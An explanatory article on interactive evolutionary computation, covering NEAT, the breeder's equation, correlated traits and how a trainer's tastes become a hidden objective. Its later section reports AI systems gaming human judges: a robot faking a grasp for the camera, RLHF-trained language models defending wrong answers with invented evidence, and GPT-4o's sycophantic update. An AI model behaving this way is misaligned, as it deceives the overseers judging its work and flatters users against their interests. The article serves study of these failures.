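# Human selection in evolutionary search: how a trainer's judgement shapes evolved agents

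## What is interactive evolution, and what does the trainer do?

Interactive evolution is a search method in which a computer program produces varied candidates and a person, the trainer, decides which of them survive and reproduce. The candidates may be pictures, melodies, car bodies or the control programs of simulated robots. Those the trainer chooses become the parents of the next round, so the population gradually shifts towards whatever the trainer keeps picking. Researchers also call the method interactive evolutionary computation. It is one of the evolutionary algorithms, which borrow from biology the principle that inherited variation and selection together produce adaptation.

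### The evolutionary loop

An evolutionary algorithm works on a population, a set of candidate solutions to a problem. *The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook on evolving neural networks by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, gives the example of a robot that has to learn to fetch a ball. The program begins with a batch of random candidates. Each has a genome, a string of genes that may be bits or ordinary numbers. Mutation changes this genome, and the program uses it to build a controller for the robot. Candidates are judged on their behaviour, which is what the robot then does, such as rolling to the ball or spinning on the spot.

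In the automatic version of the loop, a formula called the fitness function scores each behaviour, for instance by measuring how close the robot came to the ball. The program then selects parents. Truncation selection keeps only the top fraction of the population, which often leads it to converge quickly with some loss of variety. Roulette-wheel selection gives every candidate some chance of becoming a parent, with a higher chance for better scores. Crossover then combines two parents into a child. The program may cut both genomes at a random point and swap the ends, or draw each gene from either parent with equal probability. Mutation adds small random changes. The children then replace some or all of the old population. Each pass through the loop is called a generation.

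Evolution needs only some way of telling better candidates from worse, so a person looking at a screen can score them without a formula. By contrast, neural networks usually learn by backpropagation, which uses a precise measure of error to work out how to adjust every connection in the network.

### A person in place of the formula

The field's working definition comes from *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), which describes an evolutionary technique in which a human user replaces the fitness function. Takagi called this the narrow definition. The broader one covers any evolutionary optimisation with an interactive interface between person and machine, so it includes a trainer who adjusts the scoring formula without judging candidates one by one. The paper also surveyed about 250 papers, nearly all of them on the narrow kind. Graphic art and animation had the most papers,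 with 42. Industrial design had 29, music had 17, and hearing-aid fitting and the control of machines and robots had 14 each.

Takagi traced this research back to Biomorphs, a program that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote to accompany his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). A biomorph is a branching line drawing, and in the first version nine numeric genes determined its shape. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalls that the screen showed a parent surrounded by its offspring. The program made each one by slightly increasing or decreasing the value of a gene. When the user clicked on one of the offspring, it moved to the centre and produced its own offspring. Accounts differ on how many offspring each parent had. Dawkins remembered eight, an editor's note corrects this to fourteen, and Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*,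 describes a choice among nine drawings. Each biomorph had a single parent, so there was no crossover.

Making something by hand involves both producing alterations and deciding which to keep. Bullock points out that in Biomorphs the computer alters the drawing at random, and the user only decides which alterations to keep. This gives the user a good deal of influence, but a trainer can select only from what the genome can express. The nine-gene version of Biomorphs could not produce a segmented animal, however long a user kept selecting. When Dawkins enlarged the genome to sixteen genes, adding genes for segmented bodies and several kinds of symmetry, flowers and butterflies soon followed.

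People accept this arrangement because some qualities are easy to recognise but hard to write down. Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, give this as the condition under which the method is effective. For example, Takagi (2002) observed in the Japanese version of the survey that only the wearer of a hearing aid can tell how well a given setting lets them hear, so no specialist can write the formula for them. Similarly, a two-legged robot that falls over may still have swung its legs in a promising way. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, argue that an observer can see this promise, although describing it in a fitness function would probably be prohibitively hard.

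Takagi doubted that anyone could model a personal preference perfectly, so he preferred to put the trainer into the loop as a black box rather than have a model of their taste do the scoring. The trainer judges how far each candidate is from a target they have in mind, and the program searches the space of genomes for closer candidates. Human judgement varies, and the same picture may please more on one day than on another, but Takagi thought this tolerable for two reasons. Simulations that used measured fluctuations in people's ratings showed little effect on the search. The target is also a region rather than a point, because any two candidates that the trainer cannot tell apart are equally good.

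In one experiment that Takagi reviewed, people adjusted three lights on a computer-generated figure to create a given impression, either by hand or by interactive evolution. The evolutionary system helped people with little or no experience of lighting design, who could tell good lighting from bad but could not produce it themselves. It gave experienced designers no significant advantage, because they already knew what they wanted and how to get it.

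Interactive evolution remains in use. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, by blending the noise behind several parent images. In *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026), nine students did the selecting in a comparison with a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text.

### Neuroevolution and NEAT

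A biomorph's genes describe a drawing, but an agent's genes have to describe a controller, because an agent is a program that senses its surroundings and acts in them. In much of the work on robots and games, the controller is a neural network, which consists of nodes joined by connections. Input nodes receive sensor readings, hidden nodes combine the signals, and output nodes produce actions. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly it passes a signal on. Neuroevolution means evolving these weights, and often the layout of nodes and connections too.

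Many of the experiments are based on NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced in 2002 in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. More than two hundred further methods build on it, according to *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, another chapter of the 2025 textbook. A NEAT genome is a list of node genes and connection genes. A connection gene records which two nodes it joins, the connection's weight, whether the connection is switched on, and an innovation number, which is a serial number the program issues when that gene first appears.

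Every network in the first generation has its inputs wired directly to its outputs, with no hidden nodes. Mutation can then alter weights, connect two unconnected nodes, or add a node. Stanley and Miikkulainen designed the last of these to disturb the network as little as possible. The program switches off an existing connection and puts the new node in its place, giving the connection into the node a weight of 1 and the connection out of it the old weight. The network behaves almost as before, but later mutations have a new part to work on. A trainer may therefore see almost no effect on the screen when a genome changes, even if the change matters a great deal some generations later.

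Crossover between networks of different shapes is difficult because two networks can do the same job with their hidden nodes in a different order. If one parent has hidden nodes A, B, C and the other has C, B, A, their child may have C, B, C and lose a third of the information. Innovation numbers solve this by identifying genes that descend from the same original mutation. The program lines up genes with the same number and takes each from either parent at random. When only one parent has a gene, the child inherits it if that parent is the fitter one. If the parents are equally fit, the program decides at random whether the child inherits it.

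A new structure usually lowers fitness at first, since its weights have had no time to adjust, and in open competition it would die out. NEAT therefore divides the population into species of similar networks and makes candidates compete mainly within their own species. It measures the distance between two genomes as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W

where D counts the unmatched genes that fall within the range of the other genome's innovation numbers, E counts those that fall beyond it, W is the average difference in weight between matching genes, N is the number of genes in the larger genome, and the three coefficients set how much each term counts. Genomes closer than a threshold belong to one species. The program then divides each network's fitness by the number of members in its species, which stops any one species from taking over the population.

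Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT with populations of 150 on XOR, a small logic problem that no network can solve without a hidden node. NEAT solved it in all 100 runs, taking 32 generations on average. The solutions had an average of 2.35 hidden nodes, compared with the minimum of one. On the harder task of balancing two poles on a moving cart, NEAT was five times faster than the best method with a fixed layout. These runs were automatic and used a fitness function, but in interactive use too, simple networks and behaviours appear first and become more complex in small steps.

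### One session, step by step

Woolley and Stanley had people breed robots that drive through a maze. Each robot has six sensors that measure the distance to walls and four that give the rough direction of the goal. A NEAT network turns these readings into steering and speed, and the robot has 400 time steps to reach the goal.

The session begins with 12 random networks. The program runs each one through the maze and displays the results as a panel of small maps, with a trail on each to show where the robot went. At this stage a robot may do nothing, jam itself into a corner or drive in circles. The trainer looks over the trails and marks one or more that seem worth pursuing, and a green border appears around each. The trainer then presses a button labelled *Step*. The program recombines and mutates the genomes of the marked robots, with a 5 per cent chance that a child gains a node and a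 10 per cent chance that it gains a connection. The children drive the maze, their trails fill the panel, and the trainer chooses again. This goes on until a robot stops within five units of the goal. (Two further buttons, *Novelty* and *Optimize*, start a spell of automatic search from the marked robots.)

The trainer never sees a network and never has to give a reason for a choice. The reasons can also change during the search. A trainer can begin by rewarding any robot that leaves the starting chamber and later care only about one difficult corner, which a fixed fitness function does not allow. But a trainer can judge far fewer candidates than an automatic search can evaluate. Takagi put the usual limit at 10 to 20 generations because people tire, which means at most 240 candidates if each screen shows 12. Woolley and Stanley let their automatic searches evaluate up to 250,000.

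### The trainer's levers

The trainer's basic way to influence evolution is to choose which candidates become parents. In the simplest form, which Takagi called simulated breeding, the trainer either selects a candidate or does not. In other systems, the trainer rates every candidate on a scale or compares candidates in pairs. In *An Adaptive Method for Target Curve Selection* (2025), for example, listeners heard the same audio through an existing tuning and a mutant of it, and said which they preferred.

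A trainer can also weight the rewards. A fitness function still does the scoring, but the trainer decides how much each part of it counts. Takagi described a music program, Vox Populi, whose user listens to the evolving piece and adjusts the fitness function through five controls while it plays. Players of NERO, a game about training teams of simulated battle robots, similarly adjust the rewards with sliders.

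The trainer can also guide evolution less directly, by changing the training environment. Adding a wall, making a target move or putting the goal farther away changes which candidates succeed. Researchers call it shaping when the trainer starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder in stages.

The trainer can put knowledge directly into the population by giving advice or examples. *Interactive Neuroevolution*, also from the 2025 textbook, describes how both work in NERO. To give advice, the trainer writes rules such as "if there is a wall some distance ahead, move forward and turn right". The program converts the rules into a fragment of neural network, with the conditions as inputs and the actions as outputs, and adds it to every network in the population. Evolution may keep, alter or discard the fragment. In one test, robots with advice about passing a wall on the right learned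 the task faster than robots without it. When the experimenters moved the goal so that the left side was better, the advised population adapted very quickly, keeping most of the fragment and changing only the direction of the turn. To give an example, the trainer steers a robot along the desired route. The program records what the robot sensed and did at each step, trains a network to reproduce this behaviour, and writes the new weights back into the genome so that offspring inherit them.

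In 2011, Karpov, Valsalam and Miikkulainen compared these methods in a study with 16 participants, who had up to 30 minutes for each task. Each person wrote a complete script for the robot's behaviour and also used advice, examples or shaping.

| Task | Fastest way to a solution |
|---|---|
| Going around a wall | Examples |
| Catching a moving target | Advice |
| Passing through a series of waypoints | Shaping |

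Scripting did worst, behind even evolution with no human help. This pattern makes sense because intercepting a target is a general rule, a route around a wall is easy to demonstrate, and waypoints can be added one at a time. But 16 people spread over three methods is a small sample, and the participants' ratings did not always match their success, since they ranked scripting second for quality.

Finally, the trainer can save, restart or go back. Woolley and Stanley let users start again when a search seemed stuck, and counted the abandoned attempts as part of the same run. On Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, a visitor can return to an image that somebody saved earlier and breed from it in a new direction, but this recovers only the image, not the population around it.

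Trainers usually choose individuals, not whole generations. Changing the rewards or the environment alters the chances of reproducing across the population, but it doesn't select one generation over another. A trainer does that only by restarting, which discards the current generation, or by returning to a saved one, which discards everything bred since.

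## How do a few choices change a whole population?

When a trainer marks one robot out of 12, every robot on the next screen descends from it and the other 11 leave no offspring. Plant and animal breeders change their stock in the same way. They have a formula that predicts how much one round of selection will change a trait's average, and researchers have begun to apply it to evolved robots.

### The breeder's equation

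Take a measurable trait, such as a robot's speed. The selection differential, S, is the average speed of the chosen parents minus the average speed of the whole population. The response, R, is the average speed of the next generation minus that of the present one. The breeder's equation connects them:

R = h²S

Here h² is the heritability of the trait, the share (between 0 and 1) of the parents' advantage that reaches their offspring. If 12 robots average 10 units of speed and the two chosen as parents average 16, S is 6. With a heritability of 0.5, the next generation should average 13.

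Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, defines heritability as V_A/V_P, where V_P is the total variance of the trait in the population and V_A is the part that comes from genes whose effects add up. Differences in environment lower the ratio. So does epistasis, in which the effect of one gene depends on which other genes are present. A robot may be fast because of a lucky combination of genes, which crossover can break up even though each gene survives in some child. In animals, body shape and mature size usually have heritabilities of 0.5 or more, while the heritability of fertility is low.

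De Carlo, Ferrante and colleagues (2021), in *Heritability in Morphological Robot Evolution*, measured heritability in simulated robots made of bricks and motorised joints. They plotted each child's trait against its parents' average and fitted a straight line, whose slope is the heritability. They did this for two encodings, which are sets of rules for turning a genome into a robot. The genome lists the robot's parts one by one in the direct encoding, while in the indirect encoding it holds rewriting rules that the program applies repeatedly to grow a body.

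| Trait | Heritability, direct encoding | Heritability, indirect encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Number of limbs | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Balance | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Speed | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Proportion | 0.65 | 0.41 |

The missing inheritance must come from epistasis and mutation rather than the environment, because all the robots ran on the same flat ground. The equation also predicted the early course of evolution. The indirect encoding began with faster robots, but speed rose more quickly under the direct encoding over the first ten generations.

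### Where the equation fails for evolved networks

The breeder's equation assumes that offspring's traits depend linearly on their parents' traits, which holds when traits follow a bell curve. It is strictly valid for only one generation, because selection changes how common each gene is, and so changes the variance. Breeders address this with the infinitesimal model, which treats a trait as the sum of infinitely many genes with tiny effects, so that selection hardly alters the variation at any one of them. *Quantitative Genetics of Genomic Imprinting* adds that the equation is exact only without dominance, an interaction between the two copies of a gene that an animal carries. NEAT networks meet that condition because their genomes hold a single copy of each gene.

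Hill concedes that these assumptions are unrealistic but argues that the methods work, citing decades of rising milk yields. The methods probably work because so many genes are involved. The roughly 50 variants then known to affect human height accounted for only about 5 per cent of its genetic variation, so a great many more with small effects could account for the rest.

An evolved network is much smaller. One with ten inputs wired directly to two outputs has 20 weights, and a single mutation may be enough to turn a robot that circles into one that drives straight. The weights also interact, because each node combines all its incoming signals. Traits can therefore jump from one value to another, and a child of two good parents can be much worse than either.

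Saad Saoud (2026), in *The Cost of Becoming*, measured this shortfall in simulated walking robots. One encoding mapped 34 genes directly to 34 controller settings, while another first put the same number of genes through a simulated process of development. Population size, mutation, crossover and selection were the same for both. When two good parents were crossed, the child's fitness fell below the parents' average by a median of 0.16 under the direct encoding and 0.77 under the developmental one, in runs whose best robots typically scored about 1.5. The share of viable offspring was 99.7 per cent under the direct encoding and 76.3 per cent under the developmental one. The breeder's equation predicts some shortfall, because only part of the parents' advantage carries over, but it has no term for the damage that mutation and crossover do to a design that already works. Under the developmental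 encoding, this damage can outweigh the gain from choosing well.

Heritability also changes during a run. In De Carlo and colleagues' indirect runs, the unselected traits had lost most of their variety by about generation 20. Heritability estimates then became highly unstable because there was almost no variation left to measure. A trainer faces the same problem when all 12 candidates look alike, because S is then close to zero whichever one they pick.

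The equation needs a further correction when each child has only one parent, as in Biomorphs. Such a child inherits its parent's combinations of genes intact, apart from new mutations. The equation should then use broad-sense heritability, which is higher because it includes the effects of interactions between genes (epistasis) as well as additive effects. In all these cases, the equation predicts the next screen or two reasonably well but the end of a session poorly.

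### Selecting on an impression

A trainer usually picks whichever agents make the best overall impression on screen instead of measuring their speed. That impression may agree only loosely with the trait the trainer has in mind. The breeder's equation can account for this in three steps.

Breeders use the term selection intensity, i, for how far the chosen parents are above the average candidate, measured in standard deviations. Here the measure is the trainer's impression of each candidate. If those impressions follow a bell curve, i depends only on how strict the choice is. The best of 12 candidates is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, and the best two average 1.37.

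Second, let r be the correlation between the impression and the trait, and σ the standard deviation of the trait. A candidate one standard deviation above average in impression will be, on average, r standard deviations above average in the trait, so the selection differential is S = i·r·σ.

Third, multiplying by the heritability gives the response:

R = i·r·h²·σ

If the trainer judged the trait perfectly, r would be 1 and the response would be i·h²·σ. *A Systematic Narration of Some Key Concepts and Procedures in Plant Breeding* gives the same formula as the product of i, h and the genetic standard deviation, which equals hσ. The derivation assumes that nothing else in the impression is linked to the trait's genes.

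Suppose a trainer wants robots that get close to the goal, but notices smooth, sweeping trails more. The trainer's impression of a robot correlates 0.4 with closeness and 0.8 with smoothness, and both traits have a heritability of 0.5. If the trainer always picks the best of 12, closeness improves by 1.63 × 0.4 × 0.5, or about 0.33σ, per generation, and smoothness increases by 1.63 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.65σ. After ten generations at these rates, closeness would have shifted by 3.3σ, a level fewer than one in a thousand of the original robots would reach, and smoothness by 6.5σ, far beyond anything on the first screen. Real gains would be smaller as variation ran out, but the trainer would still have bred mainly for smooth trails.

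Stricter selection does not correct this imbalance. Screening 24 candidates raises i to 1.95 and screening 100 raises it to 2.51, but i multiplies both responses equally, so smoothness still moves twice as fast. Only a change in r, meaning a change in what the trainer responds to, alters the balance. Fatigue and inconsistency lower r for every trait. Stricter selection can also reduce long-term progress. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that beyond a certain point stronger selection increases the immediate response but reduces the long-term one, because the population loses diversity.

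Differences in heritability can widen the gap between how fast two traits change. Under De Carlo's indirect encoding, heritability is 0.67 for the number of limbs and 0.35 for speed. A trainer whose impression correlated 0.8 with the number of limbs and 0.4 with speed would shift the number of limbs by 0.87σ per generation and speed by only 0.23σ. Visible body features may often be more heritable than performance, since body shape also tends to be more heritable than behaviour in animals.

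### Traits that nobody chose

Some traits change even though they play no part in the trainer's impression. Breeders call this a correlated response. It happens when one gene affects several traits, which is known as pleiotropy, or when a gene sits close to a favoured gene on the chromosome and is inherited along with it. If the trainer selects directly on trait X, the expected change in trait Y is

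R_Y = i·h_X·r_g·σ_AY

where h_X is the square root of the heritability of X, r_g is the genetic correlation, which measures how far the same genes influence both traits, and σ_AY is the additive genetic standard deviation of Y. A negative r_g means that Y falls as X rises.

The best-known example is the Holstein dairy cow. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield rose 79 per cent, from 6,309 kg in 1964 to 11,324 kg in 2004. Over the same 40 years, the time a cow needed to conceive grew by about 30 days. Breeders did not want less fertile cows, but they had no genetic evaluation of daughters' pregnancy rates until 2003, so they selected for milk without any check on fertility.

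In 1964, the University of Minnesota began keeping an unselected line of Holsteins under the same conditions as a selected one. Neither milk yield nor fertility changed in the unselected line, which suggests that changes in feeding or housing did not cause both trends. Ma and colleagues compared the two lines' genomes with those of modern Holsteins and found signs of selection in 234 regions. Of these regions, 125 contained or lay close to a total of 198 genes with known roles in fertility.

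The genetic explanation is not settled. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* found no genetic correlation distinguishable from zero between milk yield and conception in its own sample, and it describes a debate over whether fertility fell because it is genetically linked to yield or because breeders neglected it. Neglect alone does not easily explain the Minnesota results, because the control line's fertility held steady even though nobody selected for it there either. Management may still affect how much fertility falls. The same paper cites herds with very high yields and above-average fertility, which it attributes largely to better feeding and reproductive care.

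Selecting for a trait in opposite directions can also change correlated traits by unequal amounts. In *Divergent selection for natural antibodies in poultry*, breeders selected one line of birds for high total antibodies and another for low. By the seventh generation, one antibody type had risen by 1.92 genetic standard deviations in the high line and fallen by 2.71 in the low line. A single gene with a dominant effect explained the difference.

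Evolved robots show the same kind of change. De Carlo and colleagues selected only for speed, but the number of limbs changed too. At first it changed faster under the encoding in which limbs were more heritable. In a neural network, one hidden node may feed both the steering and the speed outputs, so a trainer who picks robots that turn in time at corners could also get robots that slow down everywhere. Such links can weaken, however. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* reports that under selection, simulated networks evolved restricted pleiotropy, in which a gene affects only some of the traits. A session of 30 choices is probably too short for the links to weaken much.

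In small populations, traits also change by chance. If one robot out of 12 becomes the only parent, the next generation starts from all of its traits, including those unrelated to the trainer's choice. When inheritance is nearly complete, an irrelevant trait typically moves by almost one standard deviation per generation, which is more than either shift in the worked example. But these chance shifts go in random directions and partly cancel out, while the shifts caused by a trainer's steady preference add up.

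### How much information the choices carry

A trainer's choices can change a population greatly, but they specify very little about the result. A bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one of 12 candidates gives at most log₂12, or about 3.6 bits, so 30 picks give at most about 108 bits, enough to store 13 characters of plain text.

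A trainer reaches this maximum only if every candidate is equally likely to be picked before the trainer looks. In that case, Hledík and colleagues' formula for a single individual that becomes the ancestor of the whole population also gives log₂12 bits. If the trainer picks the intended candidate only half the time and otherwise picks at random from the rest, the formula gives about 0.86 bits.

Other ways of choosing carry more information than a single pick. A trainer who can mark any number of the 12 candidates gives up to about 12 bits per screen. *Information Utilization Ratio in Heuristic Optimization Algorithms* (2016) shows that a complete ranking of m candidates carries at most log m!, which is about 29 bits for 12 candidates. That is eight times as much as a single pick, but the trainer has to compare all the candidates with one another, including the bad ones.

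Biologists have argued about a similar limit in nature. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, argues that a species whose mating pairs have N offspring can gain at most about log₂(N/2) bits of design per generation, or 2.6 bits for 12 offspring. By his measure, a population that goes from half blue-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit. David MacKay had argued in 1999 that a sexually reproducing species could gain much more, on the order of √G bits per generation for a genome of G bits. In MacKay's model, every gene is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Worden replies that fitness is closer to a product than a sum, since a chain of chemical reactions fails if any one of its enzymes does. The same objection applies to a robot that must both detect a wall and turn away from it. The limit on the trainer holds whoever is right, because it comes from counting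 the available choices and requires no assumptions about genes.

Selection may have determined less of a finished design than it appears to. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, discuss a standard model in which every gene interacts with every other. A population starts from a random genome of 5 million sites and evolves until changing any single site would make it worse. On average, this takes only about 17 beneficial mutations. Every site then appears to matter, but only about one in 300,000 has changed, and the rest are as random as at the start. Real networks have fewer interactions than this model. Still, a bred robot's failure whenever one of its weights is altered does not show that the trainer's choices set that weight.

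### What the encoding and mutation supply

The trainer's choices only partly determine how the agents evolve. The rest depends on chance, through the first random genomes and later mutations, and on the encoding and the mutation operator. The encoding determines what a genome can produce and what it produces easily, and the mutation operator is the rule the program uses to alter genomes.

In *EvoCraft*, Grbic, Palm and colleagues (2020) bred structures in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Each structure's genome was a small neural network. For each position in a box, the network received the coordinates and the distance from the centre, and its output determined whether to place a block there and which type. At each generation, a person chose one structure from a set. The program gave it a score of 1 and all the others 0, then used these scores to produce a new set.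 It kept the changes small so that the person could follow them. The program also automatically gave 0 to structures below a minimum size and never showed them, so it did some of the selection before the person chose.

Each of the four runs lasted 30 generations. In three, one of the researchers picked whatever looked most interesting. In the fourth, the user aimed for a waterfall and kept choosing structures that contained water until the population settled on waterfall-like shapes. Human choice clearly had an effect, but water was already one of the materials the network could place. The network also had at least 480 weights, so if each screen had shown 12 structures, 30 picks would have supplied less than a quarter of a bit per weight.

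Grbic and colleagues conclude that the evolved objects reveal more about the encoding than about interactive evolution. This judgement rests on four runs, with no comparison in which someone chose at random, but other details of their work support it. Replacing some of the network's internal functions with sines and bell curves allowed smoother and more symmetrical structures. An automatic search for a moving machine, using the same kind of network, fell far short of its goal. Its best machines shifted their centre of mass by 0.2 blocks and then stopped, while a simple hand-designed flying machine travels 17 blocks in ten seconds.

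Another automatic search, for a tower that would reach a gold block, succeeded quickly. The gold block was ten blocks north, ten blocks west and ten blocks up, and this search used a different encoding, in which each new block could attach only to the north, to the west or on top. The tower could therefore grow only towards the gold block, so the encoding had solved much of the problem before selection began.

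Work on robot bodies supports this. *Constrained by Design* (Miras, 2021) found that two encodings led to very different bodies, controllers and behaviour, even though both grow robots from compact rules. In *Practical hardware for evolvable robots*, the designers required every skeleton to include a ring around the robot's head, so that there would always be somewhere to attach sensors and wheels. Together with the limits of the 3D printer, this rule filled the population with flat, ring-shaped robots. A trainer looking at such a population might conclude that the rings gave the robots some advantage.

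The mutation operator has a similar influence, but that influence depends on how strongly selection acts. *Robust monomer-distribution biosignatures in evolving digital biota* (2011) reports 450 runs of self-copying computer programs in which the researchers varied how often mutation introduced each instruction. An instruction called DIVIDE almost always appeared exactly once per program, however often mutation introduced it. RETURN, which is often lethal, stayed rare in nearly all runs. But the frequency of another instruction rose more than proportionally with the rate at which mutation introduced it.

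Similarly, a feature that the trainer always rewards or always rejects should follow those choices, while one that they ignore should depend largely on the program's settings. In the maze sessions, for example, the trainer saw only the trails, so the preset chances of adding a node or a connection probably influenced the size of the networks more than the trainer's choices did.

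## How do a trainer's values become the hidden objective?

A trainer usually begins with a task in mind, such as getting a robot to the end of a maze. In the simplest form of interactive evolution, the program has no description of that task and receives only the trainer's choices. A trainer who wants robots to reach the goal can therefore use the same software as one who wants them to leave graceful trails. The hidden objective is the unwritten criterion that best explains a trainer's choices, whether or not the trainer would endorse it.

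### The argument

A candidate leaves offspring only if the trainer chooses it, and the trainer chooses candidates for features they notice on the screen and like. Those features spread if they are heritable. The population therefore adapts to the trainer's choices, and it adapts to the stated task only as far as those choices reflect how well candidates perform it.

By design, only chosen candidates reproduce, apart from the effect of automatic filters like EvoCraft's. The breeder's equation implies that the features trainers like will spread. Only the claim that trainers choose what they notice and like is empirical. Some choices are careless or depend on a candidate's position on the screen, but these have no consistent direction and mostly cancel out. Trainers also cannot favour differences that the display does not show.

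A trainer's criterion can shape the results and still serve the task, as it did in Woolley and Stanley's maze runs. When they plotted where the robots in a typical run had stopped, they found far fewer points in the dead ends than under automatic search, and tight clusters at the junctions, where users had been looking for a robot that could turn the corner.

### Four routes

A trainer's values enter the objective most simply through personal taste. In *Using genetic algorithms to uncover individual differences*, Carlisi, Reed and colleagues (2021) asked 105 people to breed a happy, an angry, a fearful and a sad face. Participants picked three of ten computer-generated faces on each screen, and after six rounds the program saved their favourite. The happy faces came out much alike, but the fearful and sad ones varied widely. Sixty participants repeated the task half an hour later and again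 after 30 to 45 days, with consistent results, so the variation reflected lasting differences between people. When 108 other people named the emotions, they often misread the fearful and sad faces, which shows that a result can closely match its trainer's idea without conveying it to others.

Trainers also rely on visible signs of quality, because they often can't see the quality itself. Woolley and Stanley point out that people notice how smooth a robot's path is and whether it makes needless loops. In their view, a robot that doubles back before rejoining the right route may be as unpromising as one stuck in a dead end. Relying on such signs saves a lot of work, but a robot can stop making loops without getting better at finding the goal.

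A trainer's criteria can shift during the run, as they can in the maze sessions. A user who starts with no particular aim and then pursues an interesting behaviour takes the objective partly from behaviours seen on the early screens, so the population and the trainer's values shape each other.

Whoever builds the interface also influences every choice by setting the defaults. In the maze software, an automatic search for novelty puts the most novel robots on the first page, so users who rarely turn the page will choose mostly among those. An animator on Carlisi's team selected the 42 facial features that could vary and tied the left and right sides together to keep the faces realistic, so participants could not breed a lopsided smirk. In a later study with a similar tool, *Expression perceptive fields explain individual differences in the recognition of facial emotions* (2024), only five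 of the ten faces on each new screen were bred from the participant's selections by mutation and crossover. The program carried over the previous favourite and filled the other four places with new faces.

### Selection for appearances

A trainer who judges a display rewards any change that improves it, even if the underlying behaviour stays as bad as before. The classic case comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system that repeatedly showed a person two short clips of an agent and asked which came closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on it. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

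The evaluators saw a flat image, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it, so they could not tell the two apart when choosing. Hovering in front of the object is presumably easier to learn than grasping it. To address this, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

The correlation between how well a hand appears to grasp and how well it actually grasps can fall during a run. In the first few rounds, when the hands are clumsy, the one that looks nearest to the object probably is the nearest. Once some hands can look near the object without being near it, choosing the best-looking hand no longer improves grasping.

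Language models are harder to judge, because a wrong answer can take much longer to expose than a failed grasp. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models more correct or only more convincing. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write short programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

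After training, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for answers, depending on the reward used, but correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, evaluators accepted 70.2 per cent of wrong answers, up from 46.7 per cent. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote despite being partly wrong. The programming reward encouraged this because it required a program to pass only the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues designed it that way to imitate their evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

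Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the story experiment. The software had cut the stories so short that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model received none of the story. Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. The missing text also does not fully explain the original result, because when the stories were cut short again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell while its reward rose.

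This critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people on the scale Wen and colleagues reported, but it fits the argument about appearances rather well. Neither the judge nor the model had read the story, so neither could check the facts. The model could offer little beyond an answer that sounded convincing, and the judge could reward only how convincing it sounded.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' approval has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. The best-documented case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Small-scale trials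 had suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after release. It thinks the ratings probably amplified the problem, but it had made several changes at once, so the case does not show how much of the behaviour came from training on approval.

The same risk exists wherever a stand-in for the real goal guides improvement. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving agents, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn that a gap between the evaluation criteria and the actual objective can steer improvement off course. The risk is less clear for a trainer with a panel of 12 robots. OpenAI's 2017 system learned a backflip from about 900 human comparisons and some 70 hours of simulated practice, which gave it many chances to discover a trick. Thirty choices cover far fewer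 possibilities, so a short session is more likely to produce a simple bias, such as smooth trails, than anything as elaborate as the hovering hand. Longer automatic searches between choices would raise the risk.

### When looking right is the goal

In games, an agent's behaviour may matter only for how it looks to players. *Evolving Visibly Intelligent Behavior for Embedded Game Agents* (Bryant, 2006) gives the example of a simulated elf in an archery contest, which spoils the game if it behaves in ways that players do not expect of elves, however well it shoots. An agent may even need to play badly, but believably. Bryant describes visibly intelligent behaviour as the part of intelligent behaviour that people can observe and that strikes them as appropriate.

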